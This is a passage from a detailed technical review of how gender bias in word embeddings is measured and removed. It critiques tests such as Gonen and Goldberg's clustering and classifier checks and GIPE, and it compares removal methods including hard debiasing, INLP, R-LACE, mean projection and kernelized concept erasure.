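β also tends to be small for close neighbours, whatever the reason for their closeness. If two words each have a component of −0.3 along g, β is 66% when their cosine is 0.13 but 0.3% when it is 0.974. The 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" may therefore be a large share of a small similarity. This is a serious limitation, since Gonen and Goldberg's argument is mainly about close neighbours.

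Kumar and colleagues used β to build a measure of a whole embedding. For each word, they found the share of its 100 nearest neighbours with a β above a threshold, then took a weighted average over all the words. For a debiased embedding, they computed β from the original vectors. This is necessary because neutralised words have no component along g, so β computed from their new vectors is always zero. With a threshold of 0.05, the average was 0.038 for GloVe, 0.015 for hard-debiased GloVe and 0.052 for GN-GloVe.

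By this measure, hard debiasing removed more than half of the gendered proximity and GN-GloVe increased it. Kumar and colleagues' own method, RAN-Debias, pushes each word away from neighbours with a high β while keeping it near its original position. RAN-Debias scored 0.006, but they designed it to reduce the same β that the measure uses.

*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) describes indirect bias as "less well defined" and mentions another approach, testing whether a word's gender association can be predicted from its vector. The two approaches can give opposite results. In the three-word example, β is close to zero for "nurse" and "receptionist", but the second coordinate alone separates them from "captain".

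### A theorem in favour of projection

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that subtracting a projection can be equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. This result is consistent with Gonen and Goldberg's critique because the theorem defines "unbiased" narrowly.

Let M be the table of co-occurrence statistics that an embedding algorithm tries to reproduce, such as the shifted PMI values for SGNS. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to a list of word pairs if, for every pair (x, y) on the list,

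M(w, x) = M(w, y)

The word "door" is unbiased with respect to the pair "man" and "woman" if its entries for the two words are equal. Suppose the analyst subtracts from each unlisted word's vector its projection onto the subspace spanned by the difference vectors of all the listed pairs. By the theorem, the table rebuilt from the new word vectors and the original context vectors is then unbiased with respect to the list.

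After the subtraction, a word's vector is perpendicular to x − y for every listed pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that, with perfect reconstruction, context vectors are word vectors multiplied by a constant, so the new vector is also perpendicular to the difference between the context vectors of x and y. Its dot products with those two context vectors are therefore equal. These dot products are entries in the rebuilt table, so the word has the same entry for x as for y.

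The guarantee has several conditions:

- The algorithm must implicitly factorise a co-occurrence table, as SGNS and GloVe do.
- The original vectors must reproduce that table without error.
- The analyst must not normalise the vectors first.
- The analyst must remove the whole span of the pair differences. With ten pairs, that can mean ten dimensions instead of one.

Real embeddings don't meet the second condition, and hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it breaks the last two. It still makes each neutral word equidistant from the two words in every listed pair, but it does this by equalising the pairs.

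Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the listed pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a word debiased with "man" and "woman" may still be biased with respect to "policeman" and "policewoman", because the vector difference may not be the same for both pairs. They suggest this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender.

A longer list would help with other gendered pairs, but the definition would still not constrain similarities between neutral words. If the one listed pair differs only along the first axis, removing that axis satisfies the definition for "nurse", "receptionist" and "captain", but "nurse" remains next to "receptionist". Hall Maudslay and colleagues' classifier result showed that retraining on rebalanced text has a similar limitation.

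### Removing more than one component

If removing one direction isn't enough, an obvious next step is to remove several. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tested this on GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings. They applied PCA to the differences between gendered word pairs and removed the principal components in order. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance in the differences, the first five for nearly 80%, and the first ten for more than 93%.

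Removing the first component brought direct bias close to zero in all three embeddings, and removing more components made almost no further difference. Kresin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that direct bias is concentrated in one dimension, but the result is largely built into the measure. They define direct bias as the size of a word's projection onto a gender direction g. If g is the first component, removing it must reduce the projection to zero, whatever the embedding contains. The other components are at right angles to the first, so removing them can't change the projection.

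The variance figures are more informative because they show that about half the variation between pairs lies outside the first component. Direct bias can therefore be zero even when there are differences along individual pairs' directions. Schröder and colleagues take weak correlations among these directions as a sign that one dimension may not be enough to measure the bias.

WEAT scores changed irregularly and sometimes rose as Kresin and colleagues removed more components, and the pattern differed between embeddings. Removing any one component alone had little effect. They conclude that the associations WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions.

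A WEAT score that survives the removal of the first component fits Gonen and Goldberg's critique but is weak evidence for it. WEAT relies on an averaged gender direction, so the score may reflect only the part of that direction that the component missed. The score doesn't show that neutral words still have gendered neighbours.

A linear subspace may also be the wrong way to model gender. However, according to *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Vargas and Cotterell developed a nonlinear version of hard debiasing in 2020 and found that it was no better than the linear one.

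Kresin and colleagues report that the average distance between a word's old and new vectors rose steadily as they removed more components. This is again guaranteed, because each removal takes away another part at right angles to the rest. The overlap between a word's old and new nearest neighbours generally fell. They treat this as damage to the embedding's semantic structure, and some of it probably is, but the overlap also falls if "nurse" loses "receptionist" as a neighbour because the two were close for gendered reasons. The measure therefore can't distinguish lost meaning from successful debiasing.

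## Testing an embedding for remaining bias

After hard debiasing, every neutral word has a projection score of zero, so the score can't show whether any gender association is left. A test for remaining bias has to use the rest of the vector. Gonen and Goldberg ran five such tests, and later papers on debiasing often repeat them. The results are strong evidence that two well-known methods leave gender information in the vectors. They are weaker evidence of how much of that information is stereotype, and an embedding that passes the tests may still be biased.

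### Gonen and Goldberg's five tests

Gonen and Goldberg tested the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe, the version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate. They compared the Google News embedding with the same vectors before debiasing, and GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe trained on the same corpus. For most tests, they started from the 50,000 most frequent words, dropped those with capitals, digits or punctuation, and removed the words that each method lists as gender-specific. This left 26,189 words for Google News and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They scored each word by its projection onto "he" minus "she" in the original embedding. In four of the five tests, this score determines which words count as male-biased or female-biased.

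The clustering test takes the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and uses k-means to divide their debiased vectors into two groups. K-means places two centres, assigns each word to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its words' vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It does not use the gender labels. Accuracy is the share of words whose group matches their original gender label.

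The neighbour test measures what percentage of each word's k nearest neighbours in the debiased embedding are male-biased. Gonen and Goldberg call this percentage bias-by-neighbours and correlate it with the word's original projection score. They repeat the test for professions alone, counting each profession's male-biased neighbours.

The classification test uses the 2,500 most male-biased and 2,500 most female-biased words. A support vector machine is trained on 1,000 of these words, 500 per gender, and then predicts the gender labels of the other 4,000. Its radial basis function (RBF) kernel gives two words a high similarity only if their vectors are close together, which allows a curved boundary between the classes.

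| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classification accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Both methods lowered every figure, but not by much. Hard debiasing had its largest effect on professions, where the squared correlation fell by about a third, from 0.56 to 0.37. Which method leaves less bias depends on the test. GN-GloVe has the lower clustering accuracy, while the hard-debiased embedding has the lower figures in the other three rows.

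The remaining test is WEAT, which needs no labels from the projection. Gonen and Goldberg repeated three comparisons by Caliskan and colleagues: career and family words, mathematics and arts words, and science and arts words. Debiasing deals well with explicitly gendered words such as "girl" and "brother", so they used first names such as "Amy" and "John". For the hard-debiased vectors, the p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467. For GN-GloVe, they were 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064. The value 0.000077 corresponds to one of the 12,870 possible splits. All six associations are significant at the 5% level, though the one with a p-value of 0.0467 only narrowly so.

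The WEAT result may have a different explanation from the others. In the GloVe embedding that Dev and Phillips studied, a gender direction computed from names was 36 degrees away from one computed from ordinary word pairs. Removing the word-pair direction therefore leaves 59% of the length of the name direction. Names could keep their associations because debiasing removed a different direction from theirs, even if neutral words no longer had gendered neighbours.

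### GIPE, a measure without male and female labels

The measure that Kumar and colleagues built from β, the proportion of two words' similarity that disappears with the gender direction, is called the Gender-based Illicit Proximity Estimate, or GIPE. It starts from the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours with a β above a threshold θ:

η(w) = (number of neighbours v with β(w, v) > θ) / 100

GIPE is a weighted average of these shares:

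GIPE = Σ γ(w) η(w) / Σ γ(w)

The weight γ(w) depends on how often w is itself a gendered neighbour of other words:

γ(w) = 1 + m(w) / (ε + n(w))

Here n(w) is the number of words that have w among their 100 nearest neighbours, m(w) is the number of those for which β exceeds θ, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if six of a word's neighbours exceed the threshold, η is 0.06. If the word appears in 40 other words' lists and exceeds the threshold in ten of them, its weight is about 1.25. Kumar and colleagues count both directions because being a neighbour isn't always mutual. In their GloVe embedding, "nurse" is among the 100 nearest neighbours of "sweetheart", but not vice versa.

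At a threshold of 0.03, GIPE was 0.115 for GloVe, 0.069 for hard-debiased GloVe and 0.142 for GN-GloVe. At 0.07, the figures were 0.015, 0.004 and 0.022. The embeddings rank in the same order at both thresholds, but the value for ordinary GloVe falls almost eightfold, so a GIPE value is hard to interpret without its threshold.

RAN-Debias, Kumar and colleagues' own method, scored 0.040 and 0.002 at these thresholds, the best result at both. This is partly because the method targets neighbours with a β above 0.05. When they calculated GIPE only for the words that hard debiasing had altered, RAN-Debias still had the best score at thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, but not at 0.07, where it scored 0.011 against 0.007.

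GIPE and the neighbour correlation can also lead to very different conclusions about the same method. *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (Yang and Feng, 2019) repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests on GloVe vectors trained on the same Wikipedia snapshot that Kumar and colleagues used. Hard debiasing reduced the neighbour correlation only from 0.773 to 0.688, but it reduced GIPE by 40% to 73%, depending on the threshold. This is probably because β misses most of the similarity between close neighbours.

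### How much the results depend on the set-up

The 92.5% that people often remember from Gonen and Goldberg's paper isn't typical of hard debiasing. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, ran the clustering test on GloVe and word2vec vectors with 100, 500 and 1,000 words per gender. The table compares studies that used 500.

| Study | Embedding | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
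|---|---|---|---|
| Gonen and Goldberg | word2vec, hard-debiased | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | word2vec, hard-debiased | 99.3% | 74.3% |
| Yang and Feng | GloVe, hard-debiased | 100% | 80.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | GloVe, hard-debiased | 100% | 62.1% |
| Gonen and Goldberg | GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | GN-GloVe | 100% | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 100% | 99.7% |

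Some of these differences probably come from details of the setup. Wang and colleagues didn't scale the vectors to length 1, because they found it unnecessary, and they excluded every gender-specific word that the debiasing had used. Dropping GN-GloVe's gender coordinate can matter too. With 1,000 words per gender, it lowered the accuracy from 99.9% to 88.5%. None of this explains why the result for GN-GloVe is 85.6% in one study and close to 100% in another.

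Agreement between papers can also be misleading. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports the same clustering accuracies as Yang and Feng, to four decimal places, for hard debiasing, GN-GloVe and two other methods. Both papers used the same released vectors, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about the methods.

WEAT results vary as well. Ding and colleagues found no significant association between names and career or family words in GN-GloVe (p = 0.074), but Gonen and Goldberg found a very strong one, as did Wang and colleagues (effect size 1.82). Ding and colleagues' classifier recovered the original labels from the same GN-GloVe vectors 98% of the time. If they had run only WEAT on career and family words, they might have concluded that little bias was left.

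### Labels that come from the projection

Gonen and Goldberg criticise the projection as a definition of bias, yet they use it to label words as biased. They acknowledge this in a footnote, describing the original projection as an approximation of a word's social bias. Their positions are consistent because they accept the projection as a good indicator of bias. Random labelling errors would make the labels harder to recover, so they can't explain accuracies of around 90%.

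Systematic errors are a bigger problem. Word frequency affects projection scores, and common words lean male in the Google News vectors. If the debiased vectors still encode frequency, a classifier could recover some labels by separating common words from rare ones, which would look like remaining gender bias. The labels also miss any word that has gendered neighbours but an original score near zero.

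The circularity matters most for the accuracy measured before debiasing. The labels are computed from the original vectors, so a flat boundary perpendicular to "he" minus "she" separates the two classes perfectly. The 98.25% accuracy before debiasing therefore isn't a finding about stereotypes, and the fall to 88.88% doesn't measure what share of the bias was removed.

A more useful comparison, which Gonen and Goldberg do not report, would be with an unrelated direction. Suppose an analyst labels words by their projection onto "summer" minus "winter", removes that direction, and trains a classifier to recover the labels. The classifier would probably do well, since "beach" would still be near "sunbathing" and "skiing" near "snow". If its accuracy reached 85%, then the 89% for gender would reflect how embeddings store information more than anything specific to gender.

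One way to avoid circular labels is to fix the word lists in advance. *DebIE* (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) presents a platform for measuring and removing bias that applies clustering and an SVM to two lists supplied by the user. It tests the SVM on each word in turn after training it on all the others. But the choice of lists is then crucial. Male and female terms such as "father" and "mother" should be separable, because gender is part of their meaning. Mathematics and arts words, which DebIE also includes, would be separable by subject even without stereotypes. With eight words per list, each mistake changes the accuracy by more than six percentage points.

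Human ratings are a better source of labels than the projection. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, describes the neighbour measure as if human annotators had labelled the stereotyped words. That test would be sound, but Gonen and Goldberg used the projection to label the words.

### Extreme words and shared topics

The clustering test uses only 1,000 words, which is 4% of the Google News vocabulary that Gonen and Goldberg tested and 2% of the GN-GloVe vocabulary. The classification test uses 19% and 10%. Both tests use the most biased words, so their success doesn't show that they would also work for a word with a modest score, such as an occupation that leans slightly male. This limitation doesn't apply to the neighbour correlations, which include words with all levels of bias. In Wang and colleagues' tests on hard-debiased GloVe, including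 less extreme words didn't make clustering harder, as accuracy rose from 59.0% with 100 words per gender to 68.1% with 1,000.

A more serious difficulty is that an algorithm could separate Gonen and Goldberg's two groups of 500 words by topic, without using gender at all. They list some of the words at the top and bottom of the groups. The female group includes "petite", "bra", "breastfeeding", "sew" and "diets", and the male group includes "rookie", "training_camp", "journeyman", "teammates" and "knee_surgery". Many of the female group's words are about clothing and the body, and many of the male group's are about sport. The female group also contains "mums", which arguably should have been excluded because it is gendered by definition.

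Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, found that this pattern extends well beyond a few examples. They took the 5,000 adjectives and nouns most biased toward each gender in the Google News embedding, grouped similar words, and labelled each group's topic using a semantic dictionary. They ranked the topics by number of groups. "Clothes and personal belongings" ranked third for women and 20th for men, while "cleaning and personal care" ranked seventh for women and 68th for men. "Warfare" and "sports" ranked third and seventh for men and didn't appear for women. Unlike Gonen and Goldberg's lists, theirs include some words that are gendered by definition, but most words about warfare or cleaning are not.

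Partly because of this confound, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, reject the tests as evidence against cosine-based measures. They suggest that the recovered groups may be different types of occupation that happen to match gender stereotypes. They also suggest that the debiasing may have been incomplete, or that the bias may involve gendered word pairs outside the list used for debiasing. These last two explanations are weak defences of debiasing, because an embedding that still associates "nurse" with women through an unlisted pair is still biased.

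The random split in the classification test makes the topic problem worse. If "bra" is among the 1,000 training words and "bras" is among the 4,000 test words, the classifier can label "bras" by its closeness to "bra". An RBF kernel gives most weight to nearby training words, so the classifier works much like a vote among labelled neighbours, and its accuracy does not independently confirm the neighbour test.

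### Whether topic is a confound or the problem itself

One reply draws on Gonen and Goldberg's concern about a résumé classifier. A classifier that had learned to mark down applicants for activities more common among women could also mark them down for similar activities that weren't in its training data. If the vectors for these activities are close together, the effect on the applicant is the same whether they are close because of gender or topic.

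Recent work on language models makes this kind of inference from topic to gender more plausible. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. They used 124 stereotyped concepts, whose gender labels all agreed with association scores from GloVe vectors. The share of "female" answers was 14.2% with a neutral sentence and 34.8% when a concept associated with women was merely part of the scene. Across all concepts, this indirect mention had 73% of the effect of a sentence in which the person used the store or took part in the activity. The figure was 81% in the four models whose pronoun probabilities they could examine.

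These models evidently infer gender from topics, even when the topic gives almost no information about the person. But the experiment doesn't involve debiased word vectors or hiring decisions, so it supports only the first half of the résumé argument. The argument also requires the classifier's decision to depend on the inferred gender or on the topics themselves.

There is also a good argument against relying on clustering tests. A method that pushed "mathematician" away from "geometry" because both lean male would damage the embedding, since the two words are related regardless of gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted debiasing to preserve associations within stereotypical categories, such as words about fashion or football. A clustering test that separates football words from fashion words would count those preserved associations as remaining bias.

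Yang and Feng's argument illustrates the risk of ignoring the distinction. In their GloVe vectors, "dancer" has a cosine of 0.273 with "nurse" and 0.089 with "colonel". They treat the gap as gender bias and conclude that the similarity between words of the same gender bias should be removed. But the gap might partly reflect other differences between nurses and colonels, and their rule would also remove the similarity between "mathematician" and "geometry".

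Evidence that a classifier can recover gender associations from debiased vectors, whatever the reason, is enough for someone deciding whether the vectors are safe to use in a hiring system. But someone who claims that the similarities between words are themselves stereotyped has to show that, among words about the same topic, gender still predicts which words are near each other. Gonen and Goldberg's results are much stronger evidence that gender associations can be recovered than that the similarities are stereotyped.

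### Why a low score is weak evidence

In their 2024 paper on cosine-based scores, Schröder and colleagues note that WEAT can confirm that a model contains a stereotype but "cannot prove the opposite". They call a score trustworthy if it indicates no bias only when every tested word is equally similar to the male and female attribute words. The WEAT effect size fails this condition because it compares only the average association scores of the two groups of tested words. If two mathematics words have scores of 0.2 and −0.1, and two arts words have the same two scores, the effect size is zero, although all four words are biased.

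DirectBias also fails this condition, because its gender direction may be a poor summary of the word pairs. The WEAT score of a single word meets the condition, but only for the attribute words the analyst chose. Even an effect size above zero is hard to interpret as an amount of bias. When Schröder and colleagues selected fewer job titles for a test of DistilBERT, a small language model, the stereotypically male and female jobs became easier to tell apart, but the effect size went down.

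The same asymmetry applies to clustering and classification, although Schröder and colleagues don't discuss it for those tests. If a classifier predicts gender labels for unseen words well above chance, the vectors must contain information about the labels, but they may still contain it when the classifier fails, because this algorithm may not be able to find it with this amount of training data.

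Clustering is especially likely to miss remaining gender bias, because k-means forms compact groups, and these may reflect some other large difference between the words. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reports a clustering accuracy of 61.1% for a FastText embedding before debiasing and 60.5% afterwards. Two other Dutch embeddings scored at least 99.9% both times. The largest division among the words in the FastText embedding was probably something other than gender. Its original vectors did contain gender information, since the labels were derived from them.

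Wang and colleagues' debiasing method, Double-Hard Debias, scores well on a clustering test but leaves a strong gender association. It removes one extra direction, which they believe distorts the gender direction because it encodes word frequency, and then applies hard debiasing. To choose the extra direction, they try each candidate in turn, cluster the 500 most biased words of each gender, and keep the candidate that gives the lowest clustering accuracy. They then use clustering accuracy to evaluate the method as well. For GloVe it was 55.5%, close to chance, but in the same vectors the association of names with career and family words had an effect size of 1.53 (p = 0.0002), hardly less than the 1.55 for hard debiasing alone.

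The low accuracy may reflect a real improvement, since it was also 59.5% for a larger set of 1,000 words per gender. But that set includes the words used to choose the direction, so the result is a poor guide to how the method would do on a test it wasn't tuned for.

### Designing a better test

The steps below address these weaknesses. Some have precedents in the literature, while others are inferred from the problems above and are not standard practice.

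1. Take the labels from human ratings, such as the Glasgow Norms, and fix them before looking at the debiased vectors. The 2019 literature review describes this version of the neighbour test. Remove words that are gendered by definition, as Gonen and Goldberg did, but read through the final list to catch any that the filter missed.

2. Estimate chance by shuffling the labels many times and repeating the test, including the training of any classifier. Wang and colleagues use 50% as the baseline for clustering, but they also score each clustering by whichever assignment of clusters to genders fits better, which pushes the average above 50%. For random labels it comes to about 51% with 1,000 words and 54% with 100. Using shuffled labels to find the baseline is an inference, as is adding a control direction such as "summer" minus "winter". Shuffling shows whether a result is better than chance,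 and the control shows whether it is unusual for an embedding.

3. Compare words within a topic. Among sports, for example, the analyst can test whether those that people rate as feminine are still closer to one another than to those rated as masculine. Another option is to train a classifier on words about clothing, warfare and cooking and test it on occupations. If it still predicts the ratings, it has learned something more general than topic. Both comparisons are inferences from the confound, but Ferrer and colleagues' semantic labels offer a practical way to sort the words. Matching the words for frequency would rule out another explanation.

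4. Include moderately biased words. Wang and colleagues varied the number of words, but even their largest set contained only the extremes. It would be more informative to divide the rated words into bands, from strongly to slightly gendered, and report the accuracy for each band. This is an inference too.

5. Use several neighbourhood sizes, such as 10, 50, 100 and 500. Ding and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both used 100. A word's ten nearest neighbours may be mostly synonyms and plurals, while its 500 nearest may cover a whole topic, so a result that appears at only one size needs an explanation. Kumar and colleagues did something similar when they varied the threshold for GIPE, but varying the neighbourhood size is an inference.

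6. Judge a debiasing method by at least one measure that it didn't optimise. For RAN-Debias, that rules out relying on GIPE alone, and for Double-Hard Debias, on clustering accuracy alone. Both sets of researchers did report other measures. The general rule is an inference from how the two methods work. The same precaution applies to methods that remove whatever a linear classifier can find, which need testing with other kinds of classifier.

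7. Report a null result with its uncertainty. If a classifier gets 53% of 200 test words right, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 60%. The result is compatible with no remaining association and with a modest one. This follows from ordinary statistics and from Schröder and colleagues' point about WEAT. A fair report would name the labels, words and classifier, and say that this combination found no association larger than the interval allows.

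## Removing whatever a classifier can find

Hard debiasing removes a direction that the analyst chose in advance, and Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could still recover most of the original gender labels from the debiased embeddings. Starting in 2020, researchers used classifiers to determine what to remove. They train a classifier to predict the labels, remove the information it used, and check whether a new classifier can still predict them. This can reduce linear classifiers to chance accuracy, but nonlinear classifiers can usually still recover gender. Methods that also prevent nonlinear classifiers from doing so are recent, and most of them remove a lot of useful information as well.

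### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Its goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the labels better than always guessing the most common one.

A linear classifier for two classes computes w · x + b for each word vector x and picks a class by the sign of the result, so it uses only the component of x along w. INLP subtracts this component from every vector. The new vectors all lie in the nullspace of w, meaning that w · x = 0 for each of them, so this classifier can no longer tell the words apart. Hard debiasing subtracts the component along g in the same way, but it gets g from word pairs, while INLP gets w from the labels.

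Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new classifier can usually predict the labels from another direction. INLP therefore trains a second classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no new classifier does better than guessing. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the 150,000 most common words in a GloVe embedding. They used projections onto "he" minus "she" to label the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and a neutral group of 7,500 words with small projections. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, which the researchers expected because INLP protects only against linear classifiers.

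INLP might do better than hard debiasing because it removes more directions. One test of this compared ten rounds of INLP, counted as ten directions, with removing the differences of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten base pairs. A linear classifier's accuracy was 54.4% after INLP and 80.7% after removing the hand-picked directions, so learning the directions from labels helps. The comparison somewhat favours INLP, because its training used the same kind of labels as the test, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues chose their pairs without them.

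Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated three of Gonen and Goldberg's other tests. In the clustering test, the match between clusters and gender labels fell from 100% to 0.31%, where 0% means no relation. In the WEAT comparisons of male and female first names, none of the three associations remained significant (p = 0.855 for career and family, 0.302 for mathematics and arts, and 0.761 for science and arts).

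The neighbour test changed much less. Across professions, the correlation between a word's original projection score and the gender bias of its 100 nearest neighbours fell from 0.852 to 0.734, so the neighbours still account for over half the variation in the original scores. This is compatible with the clustering result because clustering detects one large division among all the words, which INLP has removed, while the neighbour test measures bias among the words nearest each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may keep male-biased neighbours simply because it is close to other scientific professions.

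### How many directions carry gender

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from these results that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Two papers published in 2022 reached linear guardedness on the same kind of data by removing only one direction.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) presented R-LACE, which treats removal as a game that alternates between adjusting a linear classifier to lower its prediction error and adjusting the projection to raise that error. The analyst sets how many directions the projection may remove. Removing one direction lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on the GloVe words to almost 50%, while INLP was still above chance after removing 20.

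Removing up to ten principal components of the hand-picked pair differences had no significant effect on accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the 80.7% in the earlier paper, because ten components of ten differences should span the same space as the differences. Both results still show that the hand-picked directions miss most of what a linear classifier can use.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found a much simpler method, mean projection. They average the male-biased vectors, average the female-biased vectors, and remove the direction connecting the two averages. One projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%. INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5% in their experiments, fewer than in the R-LACE experiments, perhaps because the classifiers were set up differently. With neutral words as a third class,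 two mean projections reduced accuracy to about 34%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

A small invented example shows how removing one direction can replace many removals. Suppose "he" minus "she" lies along the first axis, two female-biased words have the vectors (−1, −3) and (−1, 1), and two male-biased words have (1, 3) and (1, −1). The first coordinate separates the groups, and a support vector machine would choose it because it leaves the widest gap. Removing it leaves −3 and 1 for the female-biased words and 3 and −1 for the male-biased words, and a linear classifier can still label three of the four correctly. The line between the two group averages runs along (1, 1). Removing that direction moves both groups onto the same two points, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no classifier, linear or not, can tell them apart.

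In this example, "he" minus "she" defines the labels perfectly but is the wrong direction to remove. The reason is that the groups also differ on the second axis, where the words are more spread out. The mathematics of R-LACE shows the same thing in general for a classifier fitted by linear regression. If X is the table of word vectors, with one row per word, and y contains 1 for each male-biased word and −1 for each female-biased word, the best single direction to remove is

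Xᵀy

This is the sum of the male-biased vectors minus the sum of the female-biased ones, so with equal groups it points along the difference of the averages. INLP would first remove the direction that predicts the labels best,

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The extra factor corrects for how much the vectors vary in each direction. This improves the prediction but turns the classifier's direction away from the difference between the averages, so removing that direction leaves part of the difference for the next classifier to detect.

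The averages also matter for LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. It computes the removal from a formula instead of searching for it. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), the removal must leave every class with the same mean vector. A linear classifier's average score for a class depends only on that class's mean. If the means are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the vectors, at least for the convex loss functions normally used to train linear classifiers.

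However, equal means don't guarantee chance-level accuracy. If three female-biased words lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and three male-biased words at 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, but a cut at zero labels four of the six correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can distort the mean. They propose using a multidimensional median, and prove that in the worst case it performs nearly as well as any single projection can. But the median is very slow to compute for 300-dimensional vectors, and the mean worked well on the GloVe words.

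The two estimates of how many directions carry gender therefore measure different things. INLP keeps finding new directions because many different ones each help predict the labels. But the differences between the two groups' averages along these directions together form a single vector, and removing that vector is enough to stop linear classifiers from detecting gender.

INLP's additional rounds have other effects. When the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words were compared before and after, INLP had replaced 43 of the 120 neighbours and mean projection only 8. INLP also raised the correlation with human similarity judgements on the SimLex-999 test from 0.373 to 0.489 and lowered WEAT scores more than mean projection did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues suspected that these gains had little to do with gender, so they followed one mean projection with 34 random ones. The SimLex correlation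 rose to 0.478 on average, and the WEAT scores were similar to INLP's or slightly worse, depending on the test. Removing random directions alone didn't lower WEAT scores. INLP's good WEAT results therefore seem to come partly from having fewer dimensions, and they are weak evidence that its later rounds removed more gender.

### Why nonlinear classifiers still succeed

Two groups can have the same mean and still be easy to separate. For example, if the male-biased words surrounded the female-biased ones, no flat boundary would separate the groups, but a curved one could separate them perfectly.

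In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) asked whether hard debiasing leaves bias behind because it assumes that gender is linear. They replaced its principal component analysis with a kernel version. A kernel compares two vectors as if it had first mapped them into a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one in the original space. They found and removed the gender components in the larger space, then repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests.

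Nonlinear removal worked at best about as well as linear removal. In GloVe vectors, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel predicted gender with 97.8% accuracy before any removal, 75.7% after linear removal and 75.4% after removal with an RBF kernel. After removal with a Laplace kernel, accuracy was still 91.4%. In word2vec vectors, accuracy was 70.2% after linear removal and about 72% after removal with each of the three kernels tested. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace is suitable for representing gender bias.

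*Kernelized Concept Erasure* seems to contradict them. After gender was linearly removed from GloVe vectors, classifiers with polynomial, RBF and Laplace kernels still recovered it with 98%, 96% and 93% accuracy, and a small neural network reached 97%. The paper's introduction reports over 99%, but that matches the accuracy it reports for the original vectors.

Vargas and Cotterell compared one removal method with another, while *Kernelized Concept Erasure* tests whether gender is still recoverable at all. Vargas and Cotterell's result of 75.7% against 75.4% shows only that their kernels added nothing. It doesn't show that linear removal worked, since both figures are far above 50%. Both of their versions started from hand-picked word pairs, so neither could learn from the labels, and they acknowledge that some other nonlinear technique might do better. The classifiers in *Kernelized Concept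 Erasure* probably had more examples to learn from, since the data set contains 15,000 gendered words, while Vargas and Cotterell trained theirs on 1,000.

The table compares linear removal methods on GloVe vectors. A dash means that the paper reports no result for that classifier.

| Removal method | Linear classifier | RBF support vector machine | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing of all words (Vargas and Cotterell) | – | 75.7% | – |
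| INLP, 35 rounds | 49.3% | about 50% | 85.0% |
| Mean projection | 50.6% | – | 81.6% |
| R-LACE, one direction | almost 50% | above 90% | above 90% |
| Linear method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* | 54% | 96% | 97% |

The INLP results show that a single nonlinear test can mislead. Anyone who used only the RBF support vector machine, as Gonen and Goldberg did, would have concluded that 35 rounds of INLP removed gender completely.

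*Kernelized Concept Erasure* also introduced a kernel version of R-LACE, which worked only against classifiers with the same kernel. After removal with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with that kernel and the same settings averaged 59% accuracy, but one with different settings reached 98%. The neural network reached 97% regardless of the kernel used for removal. WEAT scores did not reflect these differences in accuracy. For science and arts words, the effect size fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every kernel, including the linear one.

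### Matching whole distributions

To stop every kind of classifier, a method has to make the whole distributions of the male and female groups match, not just their means. Three recent methods are designed to do this in different ways.

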